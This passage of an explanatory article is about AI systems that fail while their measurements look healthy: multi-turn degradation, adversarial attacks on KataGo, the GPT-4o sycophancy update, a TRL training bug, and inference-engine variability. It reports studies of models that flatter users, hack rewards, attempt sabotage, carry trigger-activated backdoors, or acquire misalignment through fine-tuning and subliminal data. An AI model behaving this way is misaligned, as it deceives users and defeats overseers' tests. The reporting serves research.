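An independent replication found smaller but still substantial losses. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on 627 of the cut-up requests. Average scores across six kinds of task fell by 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small model Qwen3-14B. These figures are not directly comparable with the 39% and 33%, which are proportions of the original score.

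Models show a similar decline on real questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions that patients had asked over several turns, with an automatic judge scoring the replies from 0 to 100. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o from 58.2 to 50.2. Claude Haiku began at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the second follow-up. The later questions differ from the first and may be harder, so the drop is weaker evidence about the effect of conversation than the controlled experiments are.

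Giving the model documents to consult does not solve the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that performance dropped when a question came in fragments, both without search and with every search method it tested. Part of the drop occurs before the model writes anything, because a fragmented question leads the search software to different documents.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause its score to drop. They replaced every earlier reply in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write its last answer again. The average score rose from 55.0% to 57.7%. This gain of 2.7 points is only about a seventh of the average drop, so most of the drop must have other causes, or causes that this edit does not remove. Neutral text of the same length as the original replies worked equally well in a subset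 of 264 conversations, which suggests that the content of the replies matters more than their length.

The average effect is small because large gains and losses offset each other. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but ruined 195 of 1,329 successful ones. Scores rose by 22.3 points for calls to software tools and fell by 13.3 points for code. Code often develops through successive drafts, so deleting them may remove useful work along with the mistakes.

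Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it got the whole request at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements would have happened anyway, because models can produce different text on a second run even at temperature zero. But when 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B were rerun with and without the edit, the edited versions still scored 8.5 points higher on average. The harmful reply was often not the latest one, so a rule such as "delete the last answer" would miss it.

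*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead argues that the models are capable enough but misjudge what the user wants. It proposes adding a second component that rewrites the user's scattered messages as one explicit request. This explanation fits the finding that models do well when they get all the details at once. Misjudged intent is a less clear explanation for errors in the final answer, because the user has supplied every detail by then.

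Simpler remedies help in part. Laban and colleagues repeated all the earlier details in each new message, which raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59.1% to 65.3%. The model scored 93.0% when it received the whole request at the start. They advise users to ask the model to collect the requirements into one message, then start a new conversation with that message.

### How a bad Go player beat KataGo

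None of these tests involved an opponent looking for weaknesses. Researchers built one for the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones and try to surround territory. A connected group of stones survives while it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to it, and comes off the board when the opponent fills the last one.

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. This can remove weaknesses, because each version faces an opponent trained to win, but it may not remove all of them.

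Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained the attacker only on its own moves. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had access to that network's output for any position, but not to its weights.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games, so they trained a second one. This attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it.

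The attacker won 97.3% of games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker was a weak Go player that human amateurs could beat. Yet KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical lost game, often until one move before the capture. Anyone monitoring that estimate would have noticed the failure too late.

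A person could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games, then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would expect to beat any opponent. Other people used similar attacks against several other leading programs.

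For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a July 2026 match with a two-stone advantage, according to the Hong Kong news report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026). The contrast gives an idea of how much one blind spot helped Pelrine, although the version and settings differed from those he faced, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move against Shin.

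### Why the ring works

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that David Wu, KataGo's creator, has proposed that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups shaped like a branching tree but not for rings. Suppose each stone passes a count to its neighbours. In a tree, every count stops at the end of a branch, but in a ring it can return to where it began, and the network may count the same liberties again. Such a simple method would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. It is a shortcut, much like using the scanner label to predict pneumonia.

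In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer said that rings are rare when the program plays itself. They also come in a huge number of variants, which differ in size, the stones inside them and the liberties of each group. Experience with ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to cover them.

A formula makes the difference between average and worst-case performance clear. Let p(x) be how often a position x occurs in normal play and e(x) the chance that the program misjudges it. Then

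average error = Σ p(x)·e(x)

where Σ means a sum over all positions. If rings make up one position in 10,000 and the program misjudges every one, they add only 0.01 percentage points to the average error. An ordinary opponent will rarely produce such a position. But an opponent who can steer the game towards one in most games will win most games. Normal play can go on for years without exposing the problem, and KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019.

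### Three incomplete defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker won less and less often against the new versions, and lost all 50 games in one test. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then examined this defence and two others, training new attackers against each defended program.

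| Defence | A new attacker's wins | Positions KataGo examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A vision transformer instead of the usual network | 78% | 65,536 |

In the second defence, KataGo trained against an attacker, then a new attacker trained against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. The final version beat the attackers from earlier rounds but did not reliably beat the last one. Another attacker, which had not played against the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. But it won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, so the training and search together made an attack harder.

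The third defence replaced KataGo's usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test whether the network's design caused the failure. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, which might have encouraged the local method of counting. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, but it also lost to rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is the practice games, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots.

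They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. One attacker got KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating earlier positions would stop it from recapturing. KataGo's network receives information about that rule as an input, but when its developer changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions did not change. His best guess is that the rule matters so rarely that the network learned to ignore it.

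A later design reduced the problem further by mixing transformer layers with conventional ones. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), it cut the attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the work of Tseng and colleagues shows that resisting a known attacker is weak evidence that a program will resist a newly trained one. In an undated interview with Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still discusses circular groups as a weakness of Go programs.

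### Does scale remove these weaknesses?

Larger networks, more data and more computing power have made language models much better on average. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) challenges the optimistic argument that the remaining odd failures will disappear in the same way. The study compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams, and asked people how hard the items were.

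Models did better on items that people found easier, but even the larger ones had no range of difficulty in which they made no errors. They improved on hard items without becoming perfect on easy ones, contrary to what people expect of a capable assistant. Early models often avoided questions they could not answer, while later models, which had more training and more tuning from human feedback, more often gave plausible wrong answers. The later models' answers also varied less with the wording of a question, though some unstable cases remained at every level of difficulty.

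"Less reliable" in that title is easy to misread, because a larger model that stops declining to answer can give more correct answers in total and also more wrong ones. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of size and tuning. The tested models are several generations old, so their failures at counting letters or adding short numbers are weak evidence about a 2026 model that writes out its steps or runs a program.

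The newer results partly support the optimist. Larger models' performance drops less when someone rewrites a request, and the two newest models in the test by Li and colleagues had the smallest drops in conversation. In the medical test, GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 17.0 points on the first question and still led by 8.8 points at the second follow-up, so conversation removed about half of its advantage.

Other results show that a team cannot infer a model's behaviour in conversation from its score on single requests. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on whole requests in Li and colleagues' test, but not the smallest drop. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* also found that the highest-scoring models were not necessarily the most robust. In the 2025 experiment, models of very different sizes all lost about 35% to 50% of their scores. A model that starts higher loses more points at the same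 percentage, so these similar percentages do not prove that scale is useless.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* argues on theoretical grounds that scaling alone cannot solve the problem. The argument is convincing for the first message, since training cannot reveal a detail the user has not yet given. It does not show that a larger model could never learn to ask for the detail, or to drop an early guess once the user provides it.

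KataGo is the clearest case of a system that is very strong on average but has a simple weakness, though it is an uncertain guide to language models. It learned from a narrow range of games against itself, while language models learn from text by millions of people, which covers far more unusual cases. But language models may be harder to repair, because people can type anything into a chatbot, while Go has fixed rules and a small set of legal moves, and KataGo's developers knew exactly which weakness they had to remove. More training has fixed the famous examples, including the strawberry question and the original ring attack, but the Go experiments give a reason to test new variants before concluding that the underlying weakness is gone.

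## How can training go wrong while its measurements look healthy?

KataGo's training worked as its developer intended, and its weakness came from the games it practised on. In other cases the fault is in the reward signal or the code that computes it, or the model learns things from its examples that nobody meant to teach. In all these cases the loss can fall and the reward can rise, because both measure only how well the model does on the objective the program actually computes.

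### The update that made ChatGPT a flatterer

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this did them no good. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update and why its checks did not stop it.

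In post-training, GPT-4o first learned from ideal answers written by people or other models. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals scored its own answers to many prompts. The signals measured qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer. They also measured how well answers followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

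OpenAI usually tests many small changes separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs-up clicks can favour agreeable answers, and memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

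A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main reward has the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two answers score equally when w, the weight on approval, is 1/3. Training favours the honest answer below that weight and the flattering answer above it. Suppose w starts at 0 and two changes each add 0.2. With either change alone, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With both, w is 0.4 and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A team that tested the changes only separately would find no problem with either.

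At w = 0.4, the model's average total reward would rise from 0.68 to 0.72 as it moved from honest to flattering answers, so someone watching only the total would see no warning. Someone who plotted the main reward separately would see it fall from 0.8 to 0.6, but would still have to judge whether the gain in approval was worth that loss.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' clicks and that GPT-4o learned to exploit it. In his view, reinforcement learning with several rewards always increases whichever reward is easiest to increase. His explanation is an outsider's inference from the postmortem, though it fits OpenAI's account. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. ChatGPT users do both when they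 rate answers with its buttons.

### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Clicks, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the answers felt helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Some testers found the model slightly off |
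| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Included no test for sycophancy |

In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others get the old one. OpenAI's test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had also been part of the training reward. The test could show that training had made the model more popular, but it was poor evidence that popularity was the right goal. The pneumonia model had a similar problem because its test patients came from the same two hospitals as its training patients.

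The expert testers had the best chance of noticing, but their instructions didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its release process. In Bajaj's terms, the blindness was largely incidental, because OpenAI could have built a test for sycophancy and required models to pass it before release.

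OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' unease outweighed the good scores. It released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert is more forgiving. He estimates that such a release involves hundreds of measurements and notes that new models often feel strange in ways that are hard to specify. Researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, so a few people's impressions seem a risky reason to hold back a model that has done well on everything else. How much weight those impressions deserved depends on how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates, and the postmortem does not give that figure.

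The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI watched the early feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

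Some people in the AI community suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, to keep users coming back. Lambert disagrees and calls it a simple training and evaluation error. He reports that leading figures in behaviour training at several companies are not trying to increase retention. His evidence comes from private conversations, but the calculation above shows that training can produce a flattering model even if nobody intends it.

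A rising reward can also hide a loss of variety. In mode collapse, a model learns a few kinds of answer that score well and gives little else. If it suggests the same good name to every new company, each suggestion still earns a high rating. Bajaj points out that scoring each answer separately cannot reveal this, so a team has to compare the answers with one another.

### A wrong average in the TRL library

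OpenAI's training program used the rewards its developers had chosen, but sometimes a program computes something different from what its developers intended. Bajaj describes such an error in TRL, a free library from the company Hugging Face for training language models.

The error affected group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers that beat the average become more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training.

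The penalty estimates the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For each token in an answer, let x be the reference model's probability for that token divided by the current model's. The penalty for the token is

k = x − ln x − 1

which is 0 when the two models agree and positive otherwise. But the program often makes several updates with one batch of answers, so a slightly older version of the model may have written them. To correct for this, it multiplies k by a ratio r, the current model's probability for the token divided by the older version's. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a page of TRL's documentation, gives this formula with a separate r for every token. It takes the formula from the technical report on the language model DeepSeek-V3.2.

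When users chose to compute one ratio for each whole answer, TRL's code did not follow the documented formula. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, a copy of that code, multiplies every token's penalty by the geometric mean of the token ratios. If an answer has two tokens with ratios of 2 and 0.5, the documented formula doubles the first token's penalty and halves the second's. The geometric mean is 1, so the code leaves both penalties unchanged.

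The two versions can have the same loss even when they train the model differently. On the first update after the model has written its answers, the older model and the current one are the same, so every r equals 1. But the update also depends on how r would change if the weights changed, which differs between the two versions.

Take two tokens again. The current model and the reference model agree on the first, so k is 0. The current model gives the second token twice the reference model's probability, so x is 0.5 and k is about 0.193. The table shows how strongly the penalty pushes each token's log-probability down, which is the slope that training uses:

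| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in both versions | 0 | 0.193 |
| Push with one ratio per token | 0 | 0.693 |
| Push with one ratio per answer | 0.097 | 0.597 |

The total penalty is 0.193 either way, and the total push is also the same. But the code with a single ratio pushes down the first token, on which the models agree, and doesn't push the second down enough. The loss graph would look the same at that step in both versions.

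Bajaj says that in affected runs the loss fell normally, the reward rose and the benchmark scores looked plausible. That is believable, but her paper shows no data from any run and no model that turned out worse. Some details are also wrong. Her formula for r divides by the reference model's probability, whereas TRL divides by the older version's. She dates the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that fixed the error to 2024, but the DeepSeek-V3.2 report appeared in December 2025. The title she gives for the pull request, read literally, describes the reverse of the fix, a change from separate ratios to an average. The mismatch between TRL's code and its documentation is better evidence for the error than her description.

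The error probably affected few people. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, from before the correction was on by default, shows that a user had to change three settings to trigger the error by turning on the penalty, choosing one ratio per answer and turning on the correction. TRL's recommended settings for GSPO, which introduced the single ratio, turn the penalty off, so anyone who followed them avoided the problem. Developers who use the penalty often give it a weight of only 0.001, so the damage may have been slight, but that would also have made it harder to notice. A programmer who copied the code into another library and tested the copy against TRL would have found that the results matched exactly, because both contained the same error.

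### Looking for errors during training

The same documentation contains another, simpler mistake. One example trains a model on maths and programming problems, with a separate reward function for each. The example data label the programming problems "code", but their reward function checks for "coding", so it gives none of them a reward. TRL skips missing rewards by design, so that each function can score only its own type of problem. A user who copied the example could train a model that learned nothing useful from half of its data.

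Training can also go wrong because two correct programs give different results. Many developers use fast inference software to write the answers and separate training software to update the weights. Hugging Face warns that the two can give a token significantly different probabilities even with the same weights. The training software then updates the weights as if the answers had been sampled from its own probabilities. The TRL library can correct for this, but only if the program records both sets of probabilities.

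*Training with Confidence* (2025), a paper by Jiang, Zhou, Xu and colleagues at the systems conference OSDI, presents a more general way to find such errors. Their program, TrainCheck, uses training runs that work to infer invariants, which are rules that should always hold. It then checks a new run against those rules while the run is in progress. One rule is that copies of the same weight on different processors must stay equal.

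During the training of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, a bug in the DeepSpeed library limited the size of some updates on one processor but not on the others, so copies of the same weights slowly diverged. The error was hard to see in the loss because each processor could still make reasonable predictions with its own copy. Comparing the copies directly would have exposed it almost at once.

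Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within a single training iteration. It also found six unknown bugs in popular training libraries. The 20 cases are a small sample that the researchers assembled themselves, so the results don't show what share of all silent errors TrainCheck would catch. Also, if a tool learns its rules from working examples that all came from a version of TRL with the wrong average, it might learn that average as normal.

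### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Training code can work correctly and still produce a model that behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it recommended dangerous actions or wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

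The researchers used control experiments to narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Another was fine-tuned on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class, and it showed no notable misalignment either. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and the context that made them harmful or harmless mattered. This resembles underspecification, because the original examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act against the user". We therefore can't tell from a low loss which rule the model has learned.

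In another version, the training answers contained flaws only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the eight questions included the trigger, and less than 0.1% of the time when they didn't. A developer who did not know the trigger could have tested the model thoroughly and found almost no misaligned answers. Attackers can exploit the same weakness through data poisoning, adding examples to the training data to plant a behaviour.

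The size of the effect varies greatly. Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions themselves, used a language model to grade the answers, and found much weaker effects in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Dickson repeated the insecure-code experiment on nine newer open models in *The Devil in the Details* (2025). The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.07% before fine-tuning to 0.68% after. It was about twice as high when the models had to answer in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, as in ordinary language.

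Other experiments produced higher rates. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice instead of code, and found misalignment rates of up to 40% in small open models. The version of the original study that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in more capable models. The 20% figure is therefore not a general estimate, but the basic finding has held up across several models and kinds of data.

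These experiments used data that few developers would choose. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) came closer to normal practice. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in environments the company used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, but it also began cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage when it worked as an agent. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but the misaligned behaviour persisted in agent tasks. A team that looked only at the reward and the chat tests would have concluded that both rounds of training had succeeded.

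The same study found that telling the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable stopped the misalignment from spreading to other tasks, although the model still cheated. This supports the idea that the meaning of the examples matters as much as the behaviour in them. Misalignment that has already spread may also be reversible. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

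### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A careful reader could have found the flaws in the insecure code, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues passed traits between models through data in which a reader would find nothing wrong. They gave a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, a system prompt saying it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed any output containing anything other than numbers and simple punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

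The method also passed on misalignment from a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers again filtered the teacher's lists and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher.

Transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contain no message that any model could read. A short derivation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let both models start from the same weights, and let T be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For some input, let g be the slope of the output with respect to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·T, the sum of each slope times the matching change in weight. If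 the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

S = η(g·T)g

where η is a small positive number. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

S·T = η(g·T)²

A square cannot be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or makes no progress in that direction. This holds whether or not the input concerns owls. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, but it covers only a single small step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and trains the student only on the tokens the teacher generated, not on the teacher's full set of probabilities.

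*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the transfer to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. When the researchers excluded these tokens from training, the transfer mostly disappeared. Small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it too, so the effect may be less common in messy real data than in the original experiments.

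However, companies often train new models on text from older ones, and the two may well share a base model. Cloud and colleagues also had language models inspect the filtered data for the trait, but they did not reliably detect it. A developer in this position learns more by finding out which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted behaviour than by reading the data.

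## How does the software that runs a model change its answers?

A well-trained model can still give worse answers in use because of the software that runs it. The model's weights are a file of numbers, which an inference engine has to load and run. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 such engines in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, and these engines save time and memory in different ways. Two engines can load the same weights and produce different text without either reporting an error.

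### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers with limited precision. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal ones. From 256 to 512 it can represent only even numbers, so the processor has to round 257. That number lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties gives 256. The sum 256 + 1 + 1 therefore depends on which pair the processor adds first:

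(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

A neural network adds up thousands of products for every neuron. To save time, a graphics processor (GPU) often splits a long sum into parts, adds up the parts simultaneously and combines them. A different split can give a slightly different total because of rounding. Some engines keep running totals in a more precise 32-bit format, which reduces rounding errors but also makes their results differ from those of engines that don't.

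Small differences in token probabilities between runs usually have no visible effect, because the most likely token leads by a wide margin. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example where the answer did change. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. The engine always picked the most likely token, so one answer continued with "know" and the other with "have". Every later token could then differ too, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

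Two runs are more likely to diverge during a long answer. If they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of diverging at each token, they stay identical through a 1,000-token answer about 90% of the time, but through 30,000 tokens of written reasoning only about 5% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these combinations, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on a maths competition, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. The competition has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. When the engine calculated with 32-bit numbers instead, the competition score did not vary.

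### Other people's requests

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the timing of parallel operations on the GPU. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, disputes this. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gives exactly the same result every time, even though the GPU works in parallel.

The post attributes the different answers to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. A large batch provides enough work for each processor core to calculate whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so a user can send the same question twice and get different answers because the server was busier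 the second time.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

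The fix slows the engine down. In a separate test with a smaller model, it lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in the SGLang engine. Most services have little reason to accept slower responses, since both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are true and neither engine setting is better on average.

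The variation still matters to developers because it can hide real faults. If a model's text changes after every update, even a harmless one, developers can't tell from a changed answer that the update broke something. The variation also adds to the mismatch between inference and training software in reinforcement learning. In one of Thinking Machines' training runs, which did not correct for that mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly with a correction, or when the inference and training software gave exactly the same probabilities.

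### A missing marker in the prompt

An engine can also change the text that the model receives. Chat models are trained on conversations in a fixed layout, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. A short piece of code called a chat template produces this layout.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the popular engine vLLM. The test consisted of 4,000 requests, many of which should lead the model to call a tool, such as a search program. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The same model on vLLM produced 218, yet 3,705 of the requests ended with the status that marks a normal finish.

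Most of the loss came from vLLM dropping one setting, which makes the template end the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the settings that the template's code declared by name. Kimi's code accepted this setting through a catch-all, so vLLM dropped it without a warning. The prompt then ended right after the user's message, and the model often continued with plain text instead of starting a reply.

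The engineer found this by building the prompt separately and sending the finished text to vLLM, which made most of the failures disappear. A second fault affected conversations with an empty message. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template copied the code for that list into the prompt. After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Another 318 were still invalid, some because the model called tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this by limiting which tokens the model can choose, a safeguard that vLLM lacked at the time.

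### Five engines and a reference

Kimi K2's problems on vLLM are a single, extreme case. For a broader comparison, Pape and colleagues ran five open models on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama. As a reference they used Hugging Face's transformers library, which is slower but widely treated by developers as the standard. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU the same, set the temperature to zero, and processed one request at a time to exclude batch effects. They tested the models on four benchmarks covering maths, science, factual questions and programming.

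The largest gap between the best and worst engine was 16.6 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47% on school maths problems with the reference and 61.87% with Ollama. But the gap was under 6 points in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and under 1 point in six.

Two of Ollama's defaults explain much of the largest gap. Ollama added a start-of-text token even when the researchers had supplied a finished prompt and told it not to change the prompt. It also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. This can stop a model from repeating itself, but a maths solution has to repeat its numbers. In a common form of the penalty, the engine divides a positive score by 1.1. If the correct number has a score of 10 and a wrong one has 9.5, the correct number's score drops to about 9.1 after it appears once, which is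 lower than the wrong number's score.

The researchers corrected each default separately and measured the gain on the school maths problems, in percentage points:

| Correction | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Ollama's extra start token | 8.34 | 7.35 |
| Turn off Ollama's repetition penalty | 1.67 | 11.67 |
| Remove LMDeploy's extra start token | No extra token reported | 4.70 |

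A user who knows about these defaults can correct them in minutes. Numerical drift, the accumulation of small rounding differences, is harder to remove because it comes from the methods that make the engines fast. One such method, prefix caching, stores the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them, which changes how the engine divides up its sums. Turning prefix caching off raised DeepSeek's science score by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 on llama.cpp. Pape and colleagues found no numerical method that consistently helped or hurt, and no single layer of the network where the differences began.

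Many answers can also change even when scores are similar. Ollama and the reference disagreed on 27.37% of DeepSeek's answers to the maths problems. Their accuracy differed by only 16.6 points because some answers changed from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safety training varied by 8.9 points between engines. A developer who tests safety on one engine and deploys on another has therefore tested a somewhat different system.

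The models had at most 30 billion weights, so the figures may not hold for the largest ones. The experiment also left out the changing batches of requests that a busy service handles. Still, gaps of a few points are larger than many reported improvements, and readers often can't check for them. Of 2,257 papers that ran open models and shared no code, only 36% named the engine they used.

### One open model, many hosts

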